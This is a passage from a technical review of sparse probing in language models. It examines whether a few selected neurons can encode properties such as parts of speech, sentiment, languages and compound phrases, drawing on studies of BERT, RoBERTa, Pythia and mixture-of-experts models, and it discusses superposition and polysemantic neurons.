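| Bottom 15% | 17.9 | 84.8 | 20.4 | 72.5 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 | 18.4 | 62.4 |

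The ranking of neurons matters less when a new probe is trained than when the original probe is masked. A new translation probe trained on only the bottom 10% of neurons, 200 in all, was right 80.6% of the time. The original probe, with all other neurons masked, barely beat 14.3%. That was the lowest accuracy in the search over penalties, where the strongest penalties presumably reduced every weight to zero.

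Redundancy between neurons explains part of this gap, but masking also hurts accuracy more when there are many labels. The probe computes a score for each tag and picks the highest. Removing 90% of the neurons changes each score by a different amount, so a wrong tag can score highest even if the remaining neurons favour the right one.

In the retrained columns, which are the fairer test, 200 neurons of the translation model lose 4.4 points and 400 lose 2.3. But even the 400 do not beat a lookup table of each word's most frequent tag. English part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of the view because knowing the word leaves so little to predict.

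Some of the other tasks leave more room. The semantic tags in the next table mark meanings such as location or month, and the morphological tags combine details such as tense, person and number. All the probes are retrained ones on the translation model:

| Task | Lookup table | All neurons | Top 20% | Top 10% | Bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
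| French parts of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 91.1 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| German parts of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.8 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 80.6 | 73.5 | 65.8 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 75.4 |

German part-of-speech tagging gives the best support for the view that a few selected neurons are enough. The full probe beats the lookup table by 4.3 points, while a probe on the top 20% of neurons beats it by 3.5 and one on the top 10% by 2.1. For English semantic tags, the full probe's lead is 5.9 points, which falls to 3.6 with the top 20% and 1.4 with the top 10%. The worst case is French morphology, where a probe on 10% of the neurons scores 14.5 points below the full probe, which itself scores below the lookup table.

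Selection made a bigger difference in the language model than in the translation model. Averaged over part-of-speech and semantic tagging, the top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by 25.5 points in the language model and 12.8 in the translation model. For German, the top 10% scored 87.2% and the bottom 10% scored 41.7%. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the translation model spreads its information more widely, but they warn that the difference may come from the architecture. A network that reads in one direction would normally have half as many neurons, so a tenth of it would be a smaller set.

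Dalvi and colleagues also used the probes' weights to measure how concentrated each property was. For each label, they counted how many of the top neurons it took to make up 25% of the weight mass. Names of months took only a couple. Full stops, question adverbs such as "when", and German postpositions took fewer than ten each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, and locations were also spread across many neurons. In general, categories with a small, fixed set of members took fewer neurons than categories that can take in new words.

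Some of the top neurons are easy to interpret. The ten words that most activate one of them are nine names of months and "presidential". Another responds to "no", "not", "nothing" and "nor", and a third to numbers. One verb neuron has high positive values for present-tense forms such as "supports" and high negative values for past-tense forms. These examples make it plausible that some properties have dedicated neurons. They don't show that two neurons identify months as well as a full probe would, since the neurons' share of the weight mass doesn't measure how accurate a probe using only those neurons would be.

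### From a tenth to a few percent

Transformers seemed to need a smaller share of their neurons. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared BERT and XLNet, two transformers with 9,984 hidden-state dimensions over all their layers, with the recurrent ELMo and a transformer version of it, T-ELMo. Their procedure was as follows:

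1. Train a full probe on the neurons of all layers together.
2. Rank the neurons by its weights.
3. Retrain a probe on the top 1% of neurons, then the top 2%, and so on.
4. Stop when the accuracy is within 0.5 points of the full probe's.

They used four tasks that label every word. Besides parts of speech and semantic tags, these were chunking, which divides a sentence into phrases, and supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,272 detailed grammatical categories. The table shows how many neurons the probes needed and how the accuracy changed, in points:

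| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%), −0.18 | 400 (4%), +0.36 | 430 (6%), −0.32 | 368 (12%), −0.26 |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%), +0.03 | 400 (4%), −0.02 | 716 (10%), +0.03 | 307 (10%), −0.12 |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%), −0.02 | 1,000 (10%), −0.45 | 860 (12%), −0.06 | 983 (32%), −0.06 |
| Supertagging | 1,500 (15%), +0.20 | 1,500 (15%), −0.16 | 2,365 (33%), −0.31 | 1,014 (33%), −0.24 |

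The share of neurons a task needs depends partly on how many the model has. Predicting parts of speech took around 400 neurons in all four models, which is 4% of BERT's neurons but 12% of ELMo's. A larger model can therefore seem to concentrate a property more, even if the number of useful neurons is the same.

The number of neurons needed also depends on how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. With a looser tolerance of about two points, 250 neurons were enough for parts of speech in BERT. For supertagging, 698 neurons scored 91.7%, compared with 92.4% for the 1,500 selected under the stricter tolerance.

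Durrani and colleagues also ran control tasks, in which each word has a random tag that a probe can only memorise. On BERT, the full part-of-speech probe was 96.0% accurate on the real tags and about 81.6% on the random ones. With 400 neurons, the figures were 95.9% and 64.2%. Dropping 96% of the neurons removed much of the probe's ability to memorise words while hardly affecting its accuracy on the real tags. This is a good argument for small probes, but it doesn't require the neurons to be special, since any small set would leave less room to memorise.

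Durrani and colleagues compared top and random neurons only by masking, but showing that selection matters would require retraining probes on random neurons. With 20% of BERT's neurons left, the full part-of-speech probe was 90.2% accurate with the top neurons and 28.5% with random ones. Retrained probes on random neurons would probably have done far better, since even those retrained on the translation model's lowest-ranked neurons did. For supertagging, the difference was small even with masking, with 75.1% accuracy for top neurons and 71.1% for random ones. Durrani and colleagues suggest that a more complex task draws on information spread more widely over the network.

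In the same year, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, looked for the smallest sets that keep at least 97% of the full probe's accuracy. They added seven tasks that concern whole sentences or pairs of sentences. Some of these needed remarkably few neurons out of 9,984:

| Task | BERT neurons | BERT accuracy, full and reduced | XLNet neurons | XLNet accuracy, full and reduced |
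|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 290 | 95.7, 94.3 | 280 | 96.1, 95.6 |
| Semantic tags | 330 | 92.2, 90.8 | 290 | 92.2, 91.1 |
| Supertagging | 330 | 89.9, 88.7 | 690 | 90.2, 89.8 |
| Chunking | 750 | 94.4, 93.8 | 660 | 94.1, 93.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 30 | 90.6, 88.4 | 70 | 92.9, 91.3 |
| Same meaning (MRPC) | 190 | 86.3, 85.0 | 170 | 85.8, 85.0 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 10 | 91.2, 90.8 | 20 | 87.4, 88.0 |
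| Entailment (MNLI) | 30 | 81.7, 81.8 | 90 | 79.0, 77.9 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 320 | 69.7, 68.6 | 400 | 70.4, 71.1 |
| Answer in sentence (QNLI) | 40 | 90.3, 89.1 | 20 | 88.3, 88.5 |
| Degree of similarity (STS-B) | 290 | 89.6, 88.3 | 300 | 88.9, 86.6 |

A comparison with a trivial baseline supports these results. For the sentence tasks, the neurons come from the vector of a special marker that the model adds to every text. In BERT's embedding layer, before any processing, this vector is the same for every text, so a probe on it can do no better than guessing. On the duplicate-question task, guessing scores 63.2%. The full probe scores 28.0 points higher, and a probe on ten neurons scores 27.6 points higher.

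However, Dalvi and colleagues first fine-tuned the models for each sentence task, training the models' own weights further on labelled examples. Fine-tuning pushes a model to gather the answer in the marker's vector, which its output layer takes as input. The ten neurons therefore show how compactly a model can store an answer after such training, but they are not evidence about how an ordinary pre-trained model stores the property. For the word-level tasks, Dalvi and colleagues left the pre-trained models unchanged, and the probes needed between 280 and 750 neurons.

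The redundancy study also reduced the number of neurons without using labels. It measured the correlation between every pair of neurons over about 44,000 words, grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together or in opposition, and kept one at random from each group. For parts of speech in BERT, this left 792 neurons, and a probe on them was 96.2% accurate, compared with 95.7% for the full probe. On average across all 11 tasks, the study could remove about 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's with almost no loss of accuracy.

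This partly supports the view. A full probe clearly uses far more neurons than it needs, because many of them are redundant. But the neurons in the reduced set were picked at random from their groups, so others from the same groups would presumably have worked as well.

The practical gains came mostly from leaving out layers. To tag parts of speech with BERT, Dalvi and colleagues ran only the embedding layer and the first two of its twelve layers, and kept 300 of their 2,304 neurons. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%. Across the word-level tasks, leaving out the later layers made BERT 2.8 times as fast on average and XLNet 6.2 times as fast. Using fewer neurons made the probe itself up to five times as fast to train.

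### Skill neurons

In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied individual MLP neurons in RoBERTa-base, a transformer similar to BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They called a neuron a skill neuron if, after prompt tuning, its activation predicted the right answer to a task.

For prompt tuning, Wang and colleagues put 127 trainable vectors, called the soft prompt, before each input. RoBERTa then fills in a blank with a label word such as "Positive" or "Negative", and training adjusts the vectors to make the right word more likely. Each vector occupies a position in the sequence, as a word would, and the attention blocks carry information from the sentence to that position. Wang and colleagues read the neurons at these positions rather than at the words of the sentence.

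For a yes-or-no task, they first calculate a baseline for each neuron N at each prompt position p. This is the neuron's average activation over the training examples. The neuron counts as predicting "yes" whenever its activation is above the baseline, which gives it an accuracy on the development examples, a separate set of labelled data. Its predictivity at that position is

Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

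The maximum is there because a neuron that is reliably wrong is as useful as one that is reliably right. If the rule is right only 9% of the time, reversing it makes it right 91% of the time, and the predictivity is 0.91. Wang and colleagues train five soft prompts from different random starting points, take the neuron's best position in each, and average the results:

Pred(N) = (1/5) Σₖ maxₚ Pred(N, p)

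Here k indexes the five prompts and p indexes the positions in prompt k. The neurons with the highest averages are the skill neurons.

Each one is in effect a k-sparse probe with k = 1 and a simpler rule than usual, because the threshold is always the mean. If one label is much more common than the other, the mean may be a poor threshold, and a trained probe could classify more accurately using the same neuron.

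Wang and colleagues tested seven tasks. Two of them, Tweet and MNLI, have three labels. For these, they split the task into two yes-or-no questions, took the best neuron for each and trained a logistic regression on the pair. They cut AG News and DBpedia, which have 4 and 14 topics, to two labels each. The accuracies in percent were:

| Task | What the labels distinguish | Prompt-tuned model | Top neuron or pair |
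|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive and negative film-review sentences | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| IMDB | Positive and negative film reviews | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| Tweet | Positive, negative and neutral tweets | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction and neither | 76.8 | 74.7 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| AG News | Business and sports | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| DBpedia | Companies and athletes | 99.7 | 99.8 |

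On six of the seven tasks, one or two neurons scored within about two points of the whole tuned model or slightly above it. On tweets, two neurons scored 14 points lower. The best neurons in an untrained control network scored 48.3% on tweets in all five runs, which is probably the share of the most common label. The shortfall is therefore worse than it looks, because the whole model beats that baseline by 21.7 points and the two neurons beat it by 7.7, about a third as much.

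Wang and colleagues got better results with a somewhat larger set. They fixed 98% of the MLP neurons in the top nine layers at their baselines, leaving about 550 active, and tuned new prompts. The model then scored 69.0% on tweets, only a point below the original, but its MNLI score fell further, from 76.8% to 70.0%. The experiment shows that the model can work with few active neurons, but it doesn't test a probe, because the attention blocks and the lower three layers were intact.

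Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, repeated the search with eight datasets. The top neurons again roughly matched the tuned model in RoBERTa, and they matched it or fell slightly short in the encoder of T5, another transformer. Only a few neurons in either model were highly predictive, most of them in the upper layers.

If these neurons carry out particular skills, similar tasks should have similar predictive neurons. Wang and colleagues tested this by ranking all the neurons in each layer by predictivity for each task. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were clearly higher between tasks of the same type, such as the three sentiment tasks, than between tasks of different types, and the difference was larger in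 the higher layers. Ackermann and Ohmer found the same pattern in both of their models.

A neuron might also just help produce a particular label word rather than track sentiment. To check, Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with random words and tuned new prompts. The neuron rankings from different sets of label words had an average correlation of 0.87, so the choice of words mattered little. Adding noise to skill neurons also reduced the model's accuracy much more than adding noise to random ones.

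### What the tuned prompt contributes

The model's own accuracy is a weak substitute for the missing full probe, because a model may not use all the information in its activations. On IMDB and QNLI, a single neuron was slightly more accurate than the model, so the model's accuracy is evidently not an upper limit on what a probe can achieve. Radford and colleagues' comparison for the sentiment neuron is more informative here, though it covers only one task.

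A second problem is that the prompt had already been trained on the task. Tuning adjusts the prompt until the model produces the right label word, and that answer has to pass through the upper layers. A neuron there may be predictive because it carries the finished answer. This is a serious possibility because Wang and colleagues found hardly any highly predictive neurons when they used each neuron's average or maximum activation over the words of a review instead of its activation at the tuned prompt.

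Chance alone is unlikely to explain the high accuracy on SST-2, despite the size of the search. Wang and colleagues chose the best of 36,864 neurons, each at the best of 127 positions and in either direction, which makes more than nine million options per prompt. For the yes-or-no tasks, they also scored the chosen neuron on the examples used to choose it. But SST-2 has 13,470 development sentences, so the accuracy of a rule that guesses at random would average 50%, with a standard deviation of only 0.43 percentage points. The luckiest of nine million such rules would be right about 52% of the time, far below the reported 91.6%. Luck could matter more in a dataset with a few hundred examples.

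Wang and colleagues reply to the worry about tuning by repeating the search without it. They tried random vectors as prompts, then prompts written by hand in ordinary language. They also tried random prompts with an untrained network, which shows what one can get merely by choosing the best of many neurons. The best neurons scored as follows:

| Task | Tuned prompt | Random prompt | Hand-written prompt | Untrained network |
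|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 52.8 |
| IMDB | 92.0 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 58.0 |
| Tweet | 56.0 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| MNLI | 74.7 | 39.8 | 40.5 | 32.2 |
| QNLI | 86.0 | 69.5 | 65.2 | 54.3 |
| AG News | 98.9 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 60.9 |

They conclude that the skill neurons arose in pre-training and that prompt tuning only makes them visible. This is convincing for the two topic tasks, where one neuron is at least 95% accurate without tuning. It is partly convincing for sentiment, since a random prompt already gives 78.1% on SST-2 but tuning adds another 13.5 points.

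The reply fails for MNLI. Guessing would score about 33%, the neurons found with a random prompt score 39.8%, and those found with a tuned prompt score 74.7%. Most of the best pair's accuracy above guessing therefore appears only after tuning. On tweets, the neurons do no better with a random prompt than in an untrained network. The best neuron may also differ between random and tuned prompts, so even the high scores don't prove that the neurons found after tuning already predicted the labels before it.

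Prompt tuning leaves the neurons' weights frozen, which further supports the case. Wang and colleagues also found that the same neurons mattered after two other kinds of training that don't change those weights. The neurons' ability to respond usefully must therefore come from pre-training. But a neuron's activation also depends on its input, which includes the tuned prompt. Anyone monitoring ordinary text for some property would have to add the tuned prompt to it or accept the lower scores.

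Ackermann and Ohmer found another reason not to use the model's accuracy as the standard. They tested the neurons on adversarial data, which are examples reworded slightly to fool a model. RoBERTa's accuracy on pairs of questions fell from 87.1% to 37.2%, and almost every neuron then had a higher predictivity than the model. This is partly because predictivity, by its formula, cannot fall below 50%, but the best neurons also beat the model on plain accuracy. Ackermann and Ohmer suggest that some of these neurons may be predictive without encoding the skill or influencing the model's answer.

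The selected neurons also changed with the data. In RoBERTa, a neuron's rank on the ordinary version of a task was almost unrelated to its rank on the adversarial, reworded version (correlations between −0.01 and 0.07). In T5, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.84, but many of its neurons are almost always inactive, which makes any two rankings look more alike. A small probe that matches a full one on familiar text may do much worse on reworded text, so it needs testing on both kinds.

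### The claim in newer models

More recent studies have extended the search to larger models and harder properties. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a 1.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5. They correlated each neuron's activation at the soft prompt with any numerical measure of interest, such as the model's error on each example, instead of measuring how often the neuron predicts a label. This let them look for neurons without first choosing a property.

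In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues searched for neurons that tracked the model's error on multiple-choice arithmetic. The inputs that activated the top neuron least were multiplications in which the last digit alone was enough to pick the right answer. The neuron apparently tracked a shortcut that nobody had labelled. Such neurons were rare, and most were not very strong predictors. In a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, the ten best neurons correlated with the label at about 0.43 or more in absolute value. A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation. Zhao and colleagues don't compare their neurons with a full probe, and they describe their evidence as purely correlational.

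*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of hidden-state dimensions holds most of the model's information about reward, meaning how well the model is doing at its task. It also reports that the positions of these dimensions carry over to other datasets and models. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* confirmed on two models that a handful of MLP neurons can be enough to detect false answers.

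*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) compares very small sets of selected neurons with random sets of the same size, a control that many of the earlier studies lack. It trains an L1 probe on the hidden states of all layers to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and raises the penalty until only the desired share of weights is nonzero. It then retrains an L2 probe on the remaining neurons, and does the same for 30 random sets of each size. Probes still worked well with 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten. The random neurons also did fairly well, but the selected ones did better, and their lead grew as the sets became smaller.

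## The case that it depends on the feature

The studies that found small sets of neurons to be enough also found large differences in how many neurons each property needs. In BERT, predicting parts of speech took about 400 neurons and supertagging took 1,500. On a second view, these differences are the main result. Some features have a nearly dedicated neuron, some need a particular combination of several, and some need hundreds, so no single k suits them all. The main evidence comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who used the same method on a wide range of features.

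### Over 100 features in seven models

Gurnee and colleagues probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven learned from the same text in the same order. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons over all its layers and the largest has 524,288. The features are yes-or-no questions in ten collections:

| Collection | Example of a feature | What the probe reads |
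|---|---|---|
| Natural language | The text is in French | Average over a passage |
| Programming language | The code is in Go | Average over a passage |
| Source of the text | It is from the US patent office | Average over a passage |
| Part of speech | The word is a verb | One token |
| Grammatical relation | The word is a subject | One token |
| Word form | The verb is in the past tense | One token |
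| Spelling and layout | The token is all capitals | One token |
| Compound words | The text ends in "social security" | The last token |
| LaTeX, a typesetting language | The token is part of a title | One token |
| Facts about people | The person is an athlete | The surname |

For each feature and layer, they used adaptive thresholding to train probes on k neurons, with k falling from 256 to 1. They measured F1 on held-out text and reported the score from the best layer.

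F1 depends on how common positive examples are. They made up 11% to 50% of the data, depending on the collection, so a rule that always answers yes would score between 0.20 and 0.67. The choice of neurons matters most when the probe uses very few. In the comparison of selection methods, neurons with the largest mean differences beat random ones by 25.9 points when the probe used one neuron and by 13.5 when it used eight.

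The best single neurons averaged about 0.83 in that comparison. That average could mean that every feature has a fairly good neuron, or that some features have an excellent one and others have none. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues looked at individual neurons.

### Three neurons for "social security"

A language model processes "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such compound words and collected short passages for each. About a fifth of the passages ended in the full phrase. In the others, a different word followed "social" or came before "security", so a probe could not succeed by detecting only one of the two words.

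On this data, many single neurons were almost perfect detectors. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven". In 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons that respond to only one feature monosemantic.

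In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that respond to "social security" but mostly not to either word without the other. All three are polysemantic, and other text can activate them more strongly, so no threshold on any one of them isolates the phrase. But the sum of the three separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

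A simplified version with made-up activations shows why adding helps:

| End of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| "prime factors" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| "blood pressure" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "credit card" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds twice as strongly to "prime factors" as to "social security", and the other two neurons each respond equally to two phrases. A probe that adds all three activations and sets its threshold at 2.5 is right every time, because "social security" is the only phrase that activates all three neurons.

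This arrangement lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose three neurons represent each phrase, and no two phrases share more than one neuron. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which form 33.6 million pairs. Each phrase uses three pairs that no other phrase can use, so the layer has room for about 11 million phrases. Noise would reduce this number in practice.

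The scheme works for phrases because a text can end in only one of them at a time. They therefore cause only what Gurnee and colleagues call alternating interference, in which one feature is present and the network must not mistake it for another. This is fairly easy to handle because the wrong feature produces only a weak signal. Simultaneous interference, in which both features are present and their signals add up, is much harder to untangle. If "prime factors" and "blood pressure" could occur together, for example, their sum in the table would be 2 + 1 = 3, the same as for "social security".

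They also looked for signs of superposition in the models' weights. Their reasoning starts from a small construction that stores n features, of which only one is ever present, in two numbers. Each feature gets a point on a circle of radius α, with equal spacing between the points. To check for a feature, a neuron multiplies the stored pair by that feature's own point, adds a constant b, called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero. The output is 1 for the right feature and 0 for all others if

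α² (1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

Packing in more features requires larger weights and more negative biases. When the number of features rises from five to 20, α² rises from 1.4 to 20.4 and the bias b falls from −0.4 to −19.4. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias and found the combination of large weights and negative biases mostly in the early layers. They infer that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

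The weights are only suggestive evidence of superposition, because other causes could produce the same pattern. The construction also has one neuron per feature. It packs the features into the vector that the neurons read, while the claim is about packing them into the neurons themselves. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive proof would require identifying more features than neurons, and they tested only 21 phrases in layers with thousands of neurons. They argue that text contains far more meaningful phrases and names than any of these models has neurons. This is plausible, and together with the three-neuron example it makes superposition a likely explanation.

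Three neurons may also be fewer than the model uses for the phrase. As Gurnee and colleagues added neurons to their compound-word probes, the loss kept falling and then levelled off abruptly. Loss depends partly on the probe's confidence, so it can keep falling after nearly every answer is right. They suggest that the point where it levels off may indicate how many neurons the model uses.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the compound-word test on newer models with 1,500 phrases. They probed the first six layers and reported AUROC. They also found the text that most strongly activated the best single neuron for each phrase, and checked whether it contained the phrase:

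| Model | AUROC, k = 1 | AUROC, k = 8 | Strongest text contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.854 to 0.891 | 0.982 to 0.991 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.946 to 0.960 | 0.990 to 0.995 | 0.6% |

The ranges are over the six layers. A probe on one neuron does well and a probe on eight is nearly perfect, but almost none of the best neurons respond most strongly to their phrase. This is good support for the finding that neurons for phrases are polysemantic. It also makes a high score for one neuron weak evidence that the neuron represents the feature. Features that a separate network learned from the activations did better on both measures.

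### One neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues expected features that describe a whole passage, such as its language, to be less suited to superposition. Many other features can be present in the same French text, so they would often interfere with the French feature. Recognising French may also mean adding up many small clues, which makes the signal more graded than on-or-off, and a weak but real signal is easy to confuse with interference. The feature also helps predict almost every word in the passage, which could justify giving it its own neuron.

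Gurnee and colleagues probed for nine human languages, nine programming languages and nine sources of text, and found neurons that activate almost only in one context. One responds to French, another to Go code and a third to documents from the US patent office. For these features, a probe on a single neuron (k = 1) is nearly enough. The Go neuron, in the seventh layer of Pythia 1B, activates on the word "return" only when the code is in Go, although many programming languages use the word. Such neurons may help a model tell apart identical tokens with different meanings. Setting a context neuron to zero worsened the model's predictions mainly in that neuron's context.

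The probes use neuron activations averaged over a passage, so a neuron that responds only to French nouns could still have a high average on French text. To rule this out, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations on every token. The examples in French and the other eight languages all came from European Parliament proceedings, which keeps the subject matter similar across languages but doesn't test the neuron on casual French or poetry.

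The French neuron also activates on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons do not activate on comments, the notes programmers write for human readers. A neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a random sample of text. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call the neurons seemingly monosemantic and say proving monosemanticity is extremely difficult.

How monosemantic a neuron looks also depends on which activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten excerpts that activated one neuron and ten that activated another, then asked which neuron another excerpt belonged to. Neurons were about as easy to tell apart as learned features when the excerpts were those that activated each neuron most strongly, but noticeably harder to tell apart when the excerpts covered the whole range of activations. The weaker activations matter for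 a sparse probe too, because its threshold may lie among them.

### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues found that features become sparser on average as models grow, meaning that a probe with few neurons does better. But the trend depends on the type of feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became sparser with size, while those for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, which surprised the researchers. Some of the simplest spelling and layout features were sparsest in the smallest models.

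One proposed explanation is that models learn features roughly in order of how much each one improves prediction. Even a small model learns parts of speech, so a larger one can improve little on them. Facts about people are less useful for prediction on average, and only larger models have neurons to spare for them.

The second explanation, which works in the opposite direction, is that a larger model may replace one general neuron with several specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one might instead have separate neurons for abbreviations, for constants in Python code and for shouting online. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons instead of one, even though each neuron is more precise. Gurnee and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the capital-letter neurons are an illustration.

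Part of the improvement with size may come from how the best layer is chosen. Gurnee and colleagues report the highest F1 on the test data from any layer, and Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers while Pythia 70M has six, so the larger model has more chances of a lucky result. This always favours the larger models, though the effect is probably small where the test sets are large.

The baseline in this part of the study is also unusual. For each type of feature, Gurnee and colleagues compared the k selected neurons with k random mixtures of all the neurons in the layer, rather than with k random neurons. Every mixture includes a little of the best neurons, which a random draw would usually miss. The comparison tests whether individual neurons are special, but it doesn't show how well other neurons would do in their place.

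Shabalin and Piotrowski's results on newer models also bear on the effect of size. They trained sparse probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and factual recall, and averaged the AUROC from the best layer for each task:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | Gain from 1 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 | 0.049 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
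| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.047 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.042 |

In each family, the best single neuron scores higher in the larger model, which agrees with the average trend in Pythia. But probes with 16 neurons improve by almost as much. From Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 8B, for example, AUROC rises by 0.022 with one neuron and by 0.019 with 16. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from larger models representing the properties more clearly, and only a little from concentrating them in fewer neurons. These scores again come from the layer that scored highest on the test data.

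### Models with many experts

A model's architecture may matter more than its size. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six such models with six ordinary, or dense, ones. They used 58 features, many similar to those of Gurnee and colleagues, and values of k from 1 to 64.

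With one neuron, the experts often came close to their best possible F1, while the dense models did much worse. The difference shrank as the probes used more neurons. Size alone does not explain the difference, since OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, outperformed the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts also did better. Mixtral, which uses two of its eight experts at a time, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128.

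The comparison favours the experts, however. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They started with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, but an expert may receive mostly positives. If 90% of its tokens were positive, labelling every token positive would give an F1 of 0.95.

The search was also very wide, covering all 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B (48 layers of 128). An average expert receives one token in 16, or about 310 of the 5,000 collected for each feature, and a quarter of these form the test set. With fewer than 80 test tokens per expert on average, the best of the 6,144 is likely to look better than it is. Both problems grow as routing becomes more selective, so they could produce some of the trend that Herbst and colleagues attribute to monosemantic neurons.

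Shabalin and Piotrowski use a check that doesn't depend on F1. For each of 1,500 phrases, they tested whether the text that most strongly activated the best neuron contained the phrase. It did for 20.1% of phrases in the routed experts of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and for less than 1% in the two dense models. So some neurons in experts seem more specific, although the best neuron still failed the test for about four out of five phrases. The difference between the models could be due to the number of neurons as much as the routing. Each layer of the mixture-of-experts model has about 90,000 neurons in its routed experts, while a layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240.

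### Why several neurons may do better than one

When a probe with one neuron does badly on a feature and a probe with several does well, the feature may be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues describe two other possibilities. The feature may be a union of narrower features, each with its own neuron, or it may be a composition, which is present only when several other features are present together.

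Their example of a possible union is whether a person is an athlete. They found separate neurons for the names of athletes in particular sports, so a probe for athletes in general would need several. Their example of a composition is whether a person is a living female footballer. A separate neuron for this would add little if the model already has one for living people, one for women and one for football. They found neurons that track a person's gender and whether the person is alive.

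With some simple assumptions, we can compare how F1 would rise in the two cases. For the union, suppose there are four equally common kinds of athlete and each has a perfect neuron. For the composition, suppose half the people in the data are alive, half are women and half play football, with no connection between the three, and that each trait has a perfect neuron:

| Neurons used | Union: precision, recall | Union: F1 | Composition: precision, recall | Composition: F1 |
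|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25, 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1, 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50, 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1, 0.75 | 0.86 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 1 | not needed | not needed |

When used to detect athletes, a single neuron for one sport has no false positives but misses three quarters of the athletes. A single neuron for women, used to detect living female footballers, finds all of them, but three quarters of the people it picks out don't fit that description. The F1 is 0.40 in both cases and rises to 0.67 with two neurons. Judging by these scores alone, someone could mistake either feature for one in superposition, even though every neuron here is monosemantic.

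One can identify a union by checking which neurons activate together, since each athlete activates only one of the sport neurons, whereas "social security" activates all three of its neurons. This check does not distinguish superposition from composition, because a living female footballer also activates all three neurons. Precision and recall don't distinguish them either, because the neurons for compound words all had higher recall than precision, as the neuron for women does in the example.

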